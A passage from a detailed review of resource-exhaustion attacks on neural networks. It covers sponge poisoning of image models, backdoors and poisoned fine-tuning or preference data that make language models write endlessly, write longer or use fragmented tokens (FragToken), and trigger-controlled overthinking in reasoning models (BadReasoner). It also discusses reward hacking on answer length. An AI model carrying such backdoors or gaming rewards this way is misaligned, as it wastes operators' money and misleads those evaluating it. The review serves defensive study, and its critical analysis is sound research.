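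Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks*, planted a backdoor called EfficFrog in such networks. On clean pictures, training rewards every classifier for correct answers. On pictures with a small trigger pattern, it rewards the intermediate classifiers for spreading their confidence evenly over all the classes. With ten classes, each class gets about 10%, well below any sensible threshold, so the network continues to the next block.

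Chen and colleagues tested EfficFrog on three kinds of network, using CIFAR10 and Tiny ImageNet and adding triggered pictures equal to 5% to 15% of the training data. Triggered pictures went through 2.9 to 4.6 blocks on average, while accuracy and computation on clean pictures hardly changed. With two ordinary backdoors that the paper uses for comparison, the networks used only 1.0 to 1.1 blocks. That comparison overstates the attack's effect, because ordinary backdoors make a network very confident in a wrong answer, so it exits almost immediately. Before any attack, the networks used 1.2 to 1.8 blocks on CIFAR10, so the amplification factor there was roughly 2 to 3. Adding only 100 triggered pictures raised the number of blocks by 17% to 31%.

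EfficFrog's published objective protects accuracy only on clean images, not on images with the trigger. EfficFrog is therefore weaker evidence than sponge poisoning that an attacker can waste computation without affecting the answers.

The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists EfficFrog as needing only partial control of training. But Chen and colleagues, who designed EfficFrog, assume an attacker who can manipulate the whole training process, such as a third-party training platform or a publisher of pretrained models. The survey lists two later backdoors as needing full control. Huang and colleagues (2024) attacked early exits, and a 2025 attack combined sponge poisoning with a trigger so that only marked pictures produce fewer zero activations.

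Other networks that adjust their computation to the input may be open to the same kind of attack. *MOAT* (2026) argues this for vision transformers, image networks that can save computation by dropping unimportant parts of a picture. If the decision to drop a part depends smoothly on the input, small changes to the input can push computation back towards the maximum. *MOAT* deals with altered inputs, but someone who controls training could try to shift the same decisions permanently.

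### Tests on phones and wearable sensors

In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023), Wang, Huang and colleagues tested the attack of Cinà and colleagues on two phone processors: the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, then Qualcomm's latest, and the older Snapdragon 845. They ran MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, two small networks designed for phones, in an app that classified CIFAR10 pictures continuously for about half an hour. They kept the phone in flight mode with the screen at its dimmest, and recorded how much of the battery each run used.

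On the newer chip, MobileNetV3 used 16% of the battery when clean and 17%, 20% and 21% under three increasingly strong versions of the attack. MobileNetV2's battery use rose from 16% to 20%. On the older chip, the changes were smaller and did not rise steadily with the attack's strength, and Wang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from them. Wang and colleagues infer that chips with more advanced accelerators are more vulnerable.

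However, the other readings in the same paper do not support an increase of a quarter or more. The app also logged current, voltage and running time. For MobileNetV3 on the newer chip, average power rose by about 12% under the strongest attack once the phone had warmed up, but the run also finished sooner, in 34 minutes instead of 37. Multiplying power by time for the whole run gives the last column of this table:

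| Network and chip | Battery used, clean → attacked | Change in logged energy |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, 8 Gen 1 | 16% → 21% | +2% |
| MobileNetV2, 8 Gen 1 | 16% → 20% | about −0.4% |
| MobileNetV3, 845 | 16% → 18% | about 0% |
| MobileNetV2, 845 | 14% → 16% | about +0.2% |

The rows for MobileNetV3 use the strongest attack. The middle-strength attack raised battery use from 16% to 20% on the newer chip, but the logged energy fell by about 6%. Both kinds of reading have problems, because Android doesn't give apps an exact measure of their energy use, the battery level comes in whole percentages, and the newer phone slows itself down when it gets hot. The experiment shows that the attack might matter on a phone, but not how much.

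Chen and colleagues ran a network with the EfficFrog backdoor on a Samsung Galaxy S9+, and pictures with the trigger drained the battery faster than the same number of clean ones. That attack makes the phone run more of the network's blocks, so it does not depend on zero-skipping. Te Lintelo and colleagues cite a one-page report by Paul and Kourtellis (2023), in which sponge poisoning lengthened running time by 13% on average and drained the battery 15% faster on low-end devices. An effect on low-end phones is hard to reconcile with the idea that newer accelerators are more vulnerable, unless something other than zero-skipping causes it.

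Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025), in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, extended sponge poisoning to models that recognise activities such as walking from motion sensors. They describe a threat to the batteries of wearable devices but don't show that the batteries would run out sooner. They ran the models on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card and estimated energy use with the software package CodeCarbon. Energy use and running time generally rose with the attacker's share of the training data, but the differences in energy use were marginal. Some readings were close to zero, probably because the models used too little energy for CodeCarbon to register. Accuracy dropped significantly when the attacker controlled 10% of the data and recovered at higher shares.

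### What depends on skipping zeros

Cinà et al. and te Lintelo et al. calculated all their energy figures with a simulator that Shumailov et al. wrote. It counts the arithmetic operations and memory accesses a network needs, assigns an amount of energy to each, and leaves out the multiplications that a zero-skipping chip would avoid. Its results show that the attacks remove zeros, but not how much a data centre would pay for energy.

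te Lintelo and colleagues add an awkward detail. Earlier papers on sponge attacks justify the threat by citing zero-skipping chip designs, but te Lintelo and colleagues write that none of the five they list was ever made in silicon. Their designers tested them in simulation too.

Manufacturers do build hardware that skips zeros. Wang and colleagues cite a Samsung phone processor, the Exynos 9820, whose AI accelerator was about three times as energy-efficient on a network with 75% zeros as on one with none. But those zeros were in the weights, which stay the same for every input, while sponge poisoning targets zeros in the activations. The result therefore doesn't measure the saving this attack would remove.

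Spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, are a clearer case. Chips such as Intel's Loihi use almost no energy where there are no pulses. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* cites an attack that flips a few bits in such a network's stored parameters so that its units fire more readily. It also notes that an ordinary dense network performs essentially the same number of multiplications for every input.

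Sponge poisoning should therefore have almost no effect on hardware that doesn't skip multiplications by zero. The poisoned network has the same layers and the same number of weights as the clean one, so the chip does the same multiplications for both. This is hard to check directly because a graphics card's energy use also varies with things like temperature, which can hide a small change in an image classifier's consumption. This is partly why te Lintelo and colleagues used the simulator.

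The attack's effect depends on the network's design as much as on the chip. When te Lintelo and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in their networks with LeakyReLU, a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of turning them into zeros, the simulated energy use was close to the worst case even without an attack. That left little room for an attack to increase it, because the energy savings come from zeros.

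### Language models

None of these attacks targeted a language model. A survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues lists six attacks carried out during training, all on networks that process images. One of the six aims to prolong the training itself. The survey also includes SAME (2023), which makes early-exit text models run more of their layers, but SAME alters the model's inputs rather than its training.

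Sponge poisoning probably works poorly on most large language models. Many of them use smooth activation functions, which rarely output an exact zero, and they usually run on graphics processors that don't skip scattered zeros. Te Lintelo and colleagues acknowledge that newer networks often use activation functions other than ReLU, but cite research suggesting that ReLU works well in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer that used ReLU could be vulnerable if its software also skipped the weights of inactive units. Early exits would be a more promising target, since they save work on any hardware.

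Even then, an attacker could only remove the energy saving on each token. If sponge poisoning raised a language model's energy use per token by 57%, the highest increase Cinà and colleagues obtained for any network, a 300-token answer would use about as much extra energy as writing another 171 tokens. Someone who controls a language model's training could instead teach it to write the extra tokens, which works on any hardware and has a much higher limit.

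## Training language models to write more tokens

An attacker who can influence a language model's training can make the model write more tokens in several ways. Some published attacks keep the model from ending its answer. Others make it write good answers that are longer than the user wanted, and one makes it write answers of normal length using more, shorter tokens. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues say that sponge poisoning also lengthens the output of language models, but Cinà and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers.

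### Why models used to stop at about 2,000 words

In 2024, many language models could read 100,000 tokens but would not write anything nearly as long. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words. None could write much more than 2,000 words. For requests above 10,000 words, the answers got shorter on average because more of the models refused.

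Bai and colleagues suspected that the models had seen too few long answers during fine-tuning. To test this, they fine-tuned GLM-4-9B on three versions of a set of 180,000 chat examples, leaving out answers longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. The resulting models could write at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The 1,000-word version kept 98% of the examples and the 2,000-word version kept 99.9%, so about 3,400 extra examples were enough to double the maximum. When Bai and colleagues added 6,000 examples with answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words, the models wrote more than 10,000 words without getting worse. This training was useful, but an attacker who can add long examples of another kind could use the same effect.

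The limit on output length varied by model and type of request. Gao and colleagues' 125 plain requests for long output produced fewer than 2,000 tokens on average, but in most of the counting tests, GPT-3.5 counted until it reached its maximum of 4,096 tokens, without any poisoning. GPT-4o stopped counting after fewer than 100 tokens on average. Longer output has since become more common, although *WritingBench* (2025) still reports that most models write at most about 3,000 tokens on writing tasks. Reasoning models often write more than that before they answer, and the plain instructions in *NaturalSloth* drew excessive output from many models in 2026. An attack that removes the limit adds less to the output of a model that already writes at length.

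### Teaching a model not to stop

Gao and colleagues tested whether someone who only contributes fine-tuning data could remove the limit with a single poisoned example. OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten examples, so they supplied nine ordinary ones and one with an extremely long, repetitive answer. The fine-tuning cost less than a dollar.

They then sent the models 100 requests to repeat something many times. After clean fine-tuning, GPT-4o's answers averaged 489 tokens and GPT-4o mini's averaged 584. After poisoned fine-tuning, every answer from both models ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens, about 34 and 28 times those averages, respectively. Scores on two sets of ordinary questions changed by at most 0.1 points out of 10.

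These factors are less alarming than they look. The test requests each asked for more than 13,000 repetitions, so a model that complied would have come close to the limit anyway. The clean models refused or stopped early, and the poisoning mainly removed that behavior. It also made the models continue to the limit whatever number the user asked for. But ordinary users rarely ask for thousands of repetitions, so in practice the attacker would have to send the requests.

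Most other kinds of request resisted the attack. Gao and colleagues tried poisoning GPT-4o mini with a single example of each kind:

| Kind of request | Result when the request matched the poisoned example |
|---|---|
| Repeating | 16,384 tokens, also with other numbers and other text to repeat |
| Counting | 16,384 tokens, but sometimes fewer when the number changed |
| Building a sequence by a recursive rule | 396 tokens on average |
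| Writing a long article | 1,433 tokens on average |
| Reproducing source code | 157 tokens on average |

The recursive sequences also reached the limit when more than one of the ten examples was poisoned, but articles and source code still did not. Gao and colleagues conclude that the attack works best on output with a regular pattern.

The single poisoned example was also a tenth of the training data. Gao and colleagues did not test how one such example affects GPT-4o when it is among thousands of others, as it might be in a business customer's dataset. In their tests on open models, they poisoned smaller shares of a larger dataset and found that 0.1% was sometimes enough, but the attacker in those tests had full control of the training.

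OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service used in the GPT-4o experiment. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs after 6 January 2027. The attacked versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and any models fine-tuned from them, shut down on 14 January. OpenAI's notice doesn't mention poisoning. The closure does not affect other companies' fine-tuning services or models that people train themselves.

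Someone who publishes model weights can go further, because they also control the training procedure. Gao and colleagues planted backdoors in four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so that any request containing the trigger would produce very long output. In one version of the attack, they changed only the training data. In another, they also changed the training objective to make the end-of-sequence token unlikely whenever the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the models scored about the same as clean ones, and their answers averaged roughly 80 to 165 tokens. With it, answers averaged between 3,000 and 9,700 tokens when only the data had been changed, and between 13,700 and 16,384 when the objective had been changed too. With the changed objective, that is 107 times the normal length on one set of questions and 142 times on the other. They did not score the quality of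 the triggered answers. They also planted similar backdoors in agents, which got stuck in loops of useless actions.

A later test reproduced only part of this. In *FragToken*, Wang and colleagues trained two backdoors of this type to compare with their own attack, and sent 50 requests containing the trigger, with an output limit of 2,048 tokens. The version based on repetition used 6.29 times the normal average of 326 tokens. It reached the limit every time, so a higher limit would have given a higher factor. The version that changed the training objective, which had been the stronger one for Gao and colleagues, raised the number of tokens by only 2%. This doesn't refute the earlier result, since the models and settings may have differed, but it suggests that the stronger attack is harder to reproduce than the original tables imply.

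An attacker may not need to influence training. In *BitHydra*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) made ten models write endlessly on ordinary requests by flipping one to four bits of their stored weights. Their scenario assumes that the attacker shares a physical server with the model.

### Longer answers that are still good

A model that repeats one phrase for 16,000 tokens is easy to spot. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) aimed for a backdoor that makes answers longer while keeping them fluent and accurate. Their attacker only needs to change a small part of the fine-tuning data, for instance through a public dataset, which requires less access than a publisher of weights has.

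Li and colleagues used two collections of documents, one of civil-rights lawsuits and one of news articles, with a short and a long summary of each document. The clean training data pairs requests for a brief summary with the short one. The attacker adds a trigger to 2% of these requests and pairs them with the long summary instead. They fine-tuned four open models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, then measured how much longer the summaries became when the trigger was present.

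The trigger made the poisoned models' summaries 6.2 to 7.3 times as long for lawsuits and 1.6 to 2.3 times as long for news articles. It changed the length of a clean model's summaries by less than 7%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' brief summaries were 95% to 112% as long as a clean model's, so testing with ordinary requests would probably not reveal the backdoor.

The difference between the two collections comes mostly from the training examples. Long lawsuit summaries averaged 157 tokens and short ones 30, a ratio of about five. For news, the averages were 200 and 65, a ratio of about three. The model learned to give the long summary in place of the short one and had no examples of anything longer, so its output was limited in much the same way as in the experiments of Bai and colleagues.

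The waste is small in absolute terms. The average lawsuit in these tests was 1,108 tokens long, and the model reads all of it whichever summary it writes. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic typically charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token. At that ratio, replacing a 30-token summary with a 157-token one makes the output about five times as long but raises the price of the whole request by only about 50%.

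The longer summaries were faithful to the documents. Li and colleagues had another language model score every summary from 1 to 5 for relevance and factual consistency, and the triggered summaries averaged higher than the brief ones on both. On lawsuits, for example, the smallest model's relevance score rose from 3.63 to 3.88 and its consistency score from 4.26 to 4.36. Li and colleagues told the scoring model to ignore length, so the scores show that the extra text wasn't padding or invention, but they don't penalize a summary for being a paragraph when the user asked for one sentence.

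Users can also get long summaries from a model without a backdoor by asking for them. When Li and colleagues put ten different words suggesting length or detail into the request, clean models wrote summaries 5.5 to 8.3 times as long as the brief ones, about the same increase as with the backdoor. The backdoor matters only because it lengthens summaries for people who asked for short ones.

### Why honest users can set it off

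Most backdoors activate only when someone who knows the trigger puts it in a request. Li and colleagues also tested a backdoor whose trigger is an everyday word that asks for brevity. Poisoned examples pair this word with long summaries, while clean examples pair a synonym with short ones. Anyone who happens to use the trigger word gets a long summary, so the attacker doesn't have to send any requests.

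The effect also spread to words that were not in the poisoned examples. Language models respond similarly to words with similar meanings, so training that changes the response to one word tends to change the response to the others. In the poisoned models, several common ways of asking for a short summary produced summaries almost as long as those produced by an explicit request for a long one. With the trigger word itself, lawsuit summaries were 6.8 times as long in Qwen3-0.6B and 7.1 times as long in Qwen3-8B. The factor listed for Gemma3-12B is only about 2, and Li and colleagues do not explain why.

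The experiment probably exaggerates how far the effect spreads. Every clean example that asked for a short summary used the same word, so even the clean models had not learned that other words for brevity mean the same thing. The clean models also wrote noticeably longer summaries in response to some of those words, though Li and colleagues report a significantly greater increase after poisoning. Ordinary fine-tuning data pairs many different requests for brevity with short answers, and these examples would work against the poisoned ones.

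### Rewarding length

An attacker can also encourage long answers without writing any themselves. Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Someone who can change the recorded preferences can train the reward model to give longer answers higher scores.

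*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) made a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write longer answers by reversing the preference in a carefully chosen 5% of the training pairs, so that the longer answer won. The average answer grew 36%, from 63 tokens to 86, and 73% of answers were longer than those of a model trained on the original preferences. Reversing a random selection of the pairs in which the longer answer had lost raised the average to only 74 tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with the carefully chosen pairs and to 13.7% with the random ones, so poisoning for length also weakened the model's safety training.

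A version with a trigger was not very selective. The average answer grew 24% longer on questions with the trigger and 14% longer on questions without it. The attacker could also see all the preferences before choosing which to reverse, which a single paid annotator normally could not. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the attack is weaker because it reaches the language model only through the reward model.

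*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) has more recent evidence that poisoned preferences carry over only partly to what a model writes, though its experiments did not involve length. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, and a tenth of the pairs were poisoned. After training, two models preferred the attacker's answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, but on new requests they produced the kind of answer the attacker wanted only 30% and 7% of the time. One possible reason is that this method teaches a model to rank one answer above another, which doesn't necessarily make the higher-ranked answer likely.

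A modest rise in length would be hard to blame on an attacker, because the same training often lengthens answers by accident. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and Goyal, 2023) found that much of the improvement in reward during such training came from longer answers. Training with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the gains over ordinary fine-tuning. The paper traced the problem mainly to reward models, which easily pick up a preference for length from the data. A model that earns a high reward without doing what the developer intended is said to be reward hacking, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting style, especially length, as the most common form.

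Developers have started to correct for this, sometimes too strongly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports length biases in every reward model tested, but several newer ones penalise long answers because they were trained on data selected to remove the preference for them. Some even score a short wrong answer above a longer correct one. Selecting data this way would probably weaken an attack like the one from 2023, since the developer is already looking for pairs in which the longer answer is marked as preferred without being better.

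### The same text in more tokens

The attacks described so far add text that a reader could notice. FragToken makes a model use more tokens to write the same amount of text.

A tokenizer, the program that converts text to tokens and back, has a fixed list of tokens. Common words usually have their own token, but the list also contains word fragments and single characters. The word "sunflower" might be one token, or "sun" and "flower", or "s", "un", "flow" and "er", or nine single letters. It could be split at any of the eight gaps between its letters, so if every fragment were on the list, there would be 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, ways to write it. When the tokenizer converts text to tokens, it always splits the same text the same way, which is called the canonical split. But a model generates text one token at a time, and normally nothing forces it to use the canonical split. The model may therefore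 take anywhere from one to nine steps to write "sunflower", and the reader sees the same word each time because the tokenizer joins the tokens.

Ordinary models strongly prefer the canonical split because a tokenizer split their training text that way, but they occasionally depart from it. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) reports that both commercial and open models often write the same text with different tokens, particularly in languages other than English, so users pay different prices for identical answers. FragToken trains models to depart from the canonical split regularly.

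Wang and colleagues measure the effect with the token inflation ratio. For each answer, they divide the number of tokens the model generated by the number in the canonical split of the same text, and then take the average over all *N* answers:

token inflation ratio = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *g<sub>i</sub>*/*c<sub>i</sub>*

Here *g<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tokens generated for answer *i*, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the number in its canonical split. A normal model has a ratio of almost exactly 1. In one of the paper's examples, a seven-word sentence that would normally take 8 tokens took 19, a ratio of about 2.4.

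They attacked four open models and tested them on primary-school maths problems (GSM8K), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) and science questions (OpenBookQA). Averages over the three tests are in the second and third columns:

| Model | Average token inflation ratio | Average accuracy, original → attacked | Maths accuracy, original → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.46 | 81.9% → 80.4% | 84.5% → 78.5% |
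| OLMo-2-7B | 1.99 | 68.7% → 75.4% | 81.7% → 78.7% |
| Falcon3-7B | 2.09 | 83.6% → 82.1% | 88.7% → 83.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 2.23 | 82.3% → 81.6% | 79.9% → 74.7% |

Wang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minor, which is fair for the averages but not for maths, where every model lost between three and six points. Llama-3.1-8B made almost 40% more mistakes on the maths problems than before. OLMo-2's better average comes mainly from the science questions, where its accuracy rose from 51% to 71%. Wang and colleagues do not explain this rise, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers produced nothing similar. A customer who tests a model on maths might well notice that something is wrong, but would find it hard to tell what without the original model for comparison.

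The maths results were weaker in both respects, with an inflation ratio of only 1.47 to 1.95. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because maths problems differ from the everyday instructions used in training. On similar instructions, Llama-3.1-8B had a ratio of 4.01. Changing how randomly the model picks its tokens or compressing its weights made little difference to the ratio.

The attacker has to limit how finely the model splits words. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to use the smallest possible tokens, the ratio rose to 4.11, but average accuracy fell to 72.4% and maths accuracy to 58%. They therefore chose less splitting to make the answers more accurate.

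The inflation ratio also gives every answer equal weight, however short, so it can differ from the increase in a service's total tokens. Suppose a model writes one answer in 40 tokens instead of 10, and another in 1,000 instead of 500. The ratio is the average of 4 and 2, which is 3, but the total number of tokens roughly doubles. In a test with 50 everyday instructions, the attacked model had an inflation ratio of 3.65 but used 2.56 times as many tokens as the original and took 2.44 times as long. Part of the difference is that its answers contained 10% fewer characters. Some of that shortening may come from the test's 2,048-token limit. At a ratio of 3.65, any answer that would normally take more than about 560 tokens gets cut off before the end.

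FragToken requires more access than the length backdoors of Li and colleagues, because the attacker has to train the model directly on the unusual token sequences. Someone who only contributes text to a dataset can't do this, because the victim's tokenizer would split the text in the canonical way before training. The likely attacker is a contractor or publisher who delivers finished weights.

A customer of a paid service could not easily tell this attack from billing fraud. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) explains that a dishonest provider can generate an answer normally and then bill for the same text split into more tokens. That fraud requires no extra computation, whereas FragToken makes the model generate the extra tokens, so an honest provider also pays for the hardware and electricity they use.

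*Tokenization Multiplicity* proposes software that lets a model generate only the canonical split. Normal models perform similarly and take about as long to run with it. The software should remove the extra tokens, but Wang and colleagues did not include it among the defences they tested. A model trained to write in fragments might also answer less accurately when the software prevents it from doing so.

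### Triggered and always-on attacks compared

An attack that makes a share *s* of requests use *k* times the normal amount of resources multiplies average resource use per request by 1 + *s*(*k* − 1).

Wang and colleagues' comparison of FragToken with other attacks makes it possible to check the formula. They took 50 attacked requests and mixed them with 200 or 450 ordinary ones, so that attacks made up 20% or 10% of the total. "Plain request" in this table means an ordinary instruction to answer at length:

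| Attack and measure | *k* | 20% attacks, formula → reported | 10% attacks, formula → reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition backdoor, tokens | 6.29 | 2.06 → 2.10 | 1.53 → 1.50 |
| Repetition backdoor, time | 9.51 | 2.70 → 2.95 | 1.85 → 1.88 |
| LoopLLM, tokens | 2.84 | 1.37 → 1.38 | 1.18 → 1.17 |
| Plain request, tokens | 2.73 | 1.35 → 1.36 | 1.17 → 1.16 |

The token figures agree to within about 2%. The largest gap is in the time taken by the repetition backdoor. Using the attacked requests' share of traffic as *s* assumes that they normally take as long as the others, but these 50 normally took slightly longer than average. The reported figure implies that they accounted for about 23% of the normal running time but only 20% of the requests. Setting *s* to 0.23 gives 2.96 and also matches the reported times for the other attacks. So *s* should be the attacked requests' share of normal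 resource use, which can differ from their share of traffic.

This matters a lot for the backdoor that honest users can set off. Suppose one in five users of a service asks for a short summary of 30 tokens and the others get 157 tokens. If the backdoor gives everyone 157 tokens, putting 20% into the formula gives an estimated 85% rise in output. The actual rise is 19%, because the short summaries originally made up less than 5% of the tokens.

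The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it seems. Wang and colleagues recorded the resources each request used and added up the results, so the formula was almost bound to fit. They did not run the mixed traffic through a busy server, where a few very long answers might delay other people's requests.

FragToken also affects ordinary requests, so adding more of them does not shrink its effect. Its time factor was 2.44 on the original 50 requests, 2.76 with 200 ordinary requests added and 2.56 with 450 added. The factor varies because each set contains different requests.

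A triggered attack can still cost a service more if its factor is large enough. It matches an always-on attack with factor *c* when *s* = (*c* − 1)/(*k* − 1). These are the shares of normal output that each attack would need to affect to match the 2.56-fold increase in tokens from FragToken:

| Triggered attack | *k* | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Endless output on open models, limit of 16,384 tokens | 107 | 1.5% |
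| Repetition backdoor, limit of 2,048 tokens | 6.29 | 29% |
| Length backdoor, lawsuit summaries | 6.2 to 7.3 | 25% to 30% |
| Length backdoor, news summaries | 1.6 to 2.3 | not possible |

The comparison is rough because the factors come from different models and tasks, but it shows that the output limit strongly affects how many requests an attacker must trigger. A small number can waste as much as an always-on attack when the limit is high, but matching that attack under a low limit takes more than a quarter of the traffic.

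On a service that handles a million requests a day, even 1.5% means the attacker has to get the trigger into about 15,000 requests every day. If the service charges $10 per million output tokens, sending those requests directly would cost the attacker about $2,460 a day if every answer ran to the 16,384-token limit, whereas FragToken costs the attacker nothing once the customer has the model.

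## Training reasoning models to think too long

Users may never read a model's reasoning trace, and a long one doesn't look suspicious. Reasoning models often write more than a problem needs even when nobody has tampered with them, so it's hard to say how long a normal trace should be.

### How much models overthink without an attacker

Researchers usually measure overthinking by cutting a reasoning trace short, making the model answer from what it has written so far, and checking the answer. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut each trace at many points and generated 16 answers from each point. They tested six open models on competition maths, science questions and programming. The models averaged 8,281 thinking tokens per question. On average, 64% of these came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy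 at the end of the trace was 9 percentage points below the peak.

Both figures probably overstate the waste. Accuracy based on 16 answers is noisy, and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually above the true value, which makes the full trace look worse by comparison. Under the paper's definition of redundancy, a trace that never leads to a correct answer is also 100% redundant, because accuracy is already at its maximum, zero, before the model starts thinking. Picking the best stopping point also requires already knowing the right answer.

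Other definitions give different figures. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts the tokens a model writes after it first reaches its final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked only at traces that led to correct answers, and counted the steps after the point where the model could first answer correctly. They then repeated the test with GPT-4o mini answering from the partial trace instead.

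| Source | What counts as redundant | Share of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Tokens after accuracy first peaks | 64% |
| *Stop When Reasoning Converges* | Tokens after the model first reaches its final answer | 41% to 52% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Steps after the model can first answer correctly | 61% to 93% |
| Zhai and colleagues, with GPT-4o mini answering | Steps after GPT-4o mini can first answer correctly | 31% to 60% |

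Zhai and colleagues used two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step of the trace was enough to solve the problem at least half the time. This partly reflects the models' ability to solve many of these problems with hardly any thinking. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 19 on the hardest. A model that always stopped after one step would save a lot of tokens but fail many of the hard problems.

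Newer commercial models vary just as much. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025; later revised to cover models from 2026) compared accuracy and output length on 200 questions. GPT-5.4 at medium effort got 82.0% right with an average of 3,177 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its maximum setting got 82.5% right with 83,585 tokens, about 26 times as many. The benchmark deliberately uses questions on which models differ widely in length, so the gap on ordinary questions is probably smaller. On the same questions, Claude Opus 4.7 used about a quarter as many tokens as Opus 4.6, with 83.0% accuracy instead of 84.5%. A backdoor that makes a model write three or four times as much therefore stays within the range of differences between legitimate models.

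### Why training allows long traces

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, regardless of how long the reasoning trace is. *CODA* (2026) describes a model trained this way that restates the problem and adds irrelevant detail on trivial arithmetic tasks.

Zhai and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their simplified version of reasoning, a problem requires *K* successful steps. At each turn, the model can attempt a step, which succeeds with probability *p*, write something that makes no progress, or stop. Training maximises

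P(at least *K* successes) − *λ* E[*T*]

where *T* is the number of turns and *λ* is the penalty for each one. If the reward ignores length, *λ* is zero. Zhai and colleagues claim to prove that in this case no model with a finite average stopping time is optimal, so overthinking is built into the way developers train these models.

The claim is too strong. It holds only if the model can't detect whether its steps have succeeded, because one more attempt then always raises the chance of success a little. A model that can detect success can stop after *K* successful steps. This takes *K*/*p* attempts on average, or eight if *K* is 4 and *p* is one half, and earns the full reward every time. Continuing past that point neither raises nor lowers the reward. A reward that ignores length therefore encourages extra attempts when the model can't detect whether it has solved the problem, and doesn't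 discourage them otherwise. With a length penalty, another attempt is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than *λ*.

This makes the attack easier, because the model can already double-check, reconsider and try another method, and little makes it stop.

### BadReasoner

In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor whose effect the attacker can adjust. The trigger comes in several strengths. In the poisoned training examples, a trigger of strength one appears with a correct reasoning trace that has one redundant checking step added, and a trigger of strength two appears with a trace that has two. The answers stay correct. In their scenario, the attacker publishes the model and later sends requests containing the trigger to anyone who deploys it.

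They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 300 examples each, of which 200 were poisoned. For comparison, they fine-tuned clean versions on the original 300 examples. They then tested both on 100 questions from each of three sets: GSM8K, MATH-500 and CoT-Flan, which covers common sense and logic. These are results for two of the models with the trigger at strength two:

| Model and questions | Output tokens, clean → backdoored | Accuracy, clean → backdoored |
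|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, GSM8K | 130 → 458 | 61% → 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, MATH-500 | 266 → 859 | 28% → 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, CoT-Flan | 50 → 276 | 59% → 68% |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 145 → 424 | 88% → 88% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 273 → 891 | 50% → 78% |
| QwQ-32B, CoT-Flan | 48 → 280 | 58% → 86% |

The strength of the trigger controls the length of the output. Outputs at strength two were typically 20% to 50% longer than at strength one. Models trained on strengths one to three also wrote more at strength four, which they had never seen. In a test on the smallest DeepSeek model, 20 poisoned examples of each strength were enough for the model to distinguish between the strengths. But the training data included only 100 clean examples, so poisoned examples still made up 29% of it.

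The extra reasoning may not have been wasted. With the trigger at strength two, accuracy rose in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and question set and stayed the same in the other two. Yi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the added steps improve accuracy just as other extra thinking does.

The clean models they used for comparison also thought unusually little. The original traces in the training data were mostly under 500 tokens, and fine-tuning on them seems to have shortened the models' reasoning. In tests by Miao and colleagues, an untouched QwQ-32B averaged 991 tokens on GSM8K, more than twice as many as the backdoored version wrote with the trigger. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an untouched 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, where it averaged 3,852 tokens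 and solved 89% of the problems. None of BadReasoner's triggered models averaged more than 900 tokens on MATH-500 or solved more than 78%.

The experiment shows that an attacker can teach a model to adjust the length of its reasoning on command. It doesn't show that the attack makes a good reasoning model overthink, because the fine-tuning shortened the models' reasoning and the trigger restored only some of it. The backdoor was also sometimes visible without the trigger. On untriggered CoT-Flan questions, the backdoored QwQ-32B wrote 87 tokens instead of 50 and scored 86% instead of 52%.

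### BadThink

Liu and colleagues' backdoor adds far more text. Each poisoned example pairs the trigger with a long passage, followed by the original reasoning and answer. Another language model writes the passage, which must be fluent and on topic but contain no step towards a solution.

Liu and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 500 training examples, usually with 30% of them poisoned. These are the results for the longer of the two passages in their main tests. The factors compare the length of the reasoning trace with the trigger to its normal length:

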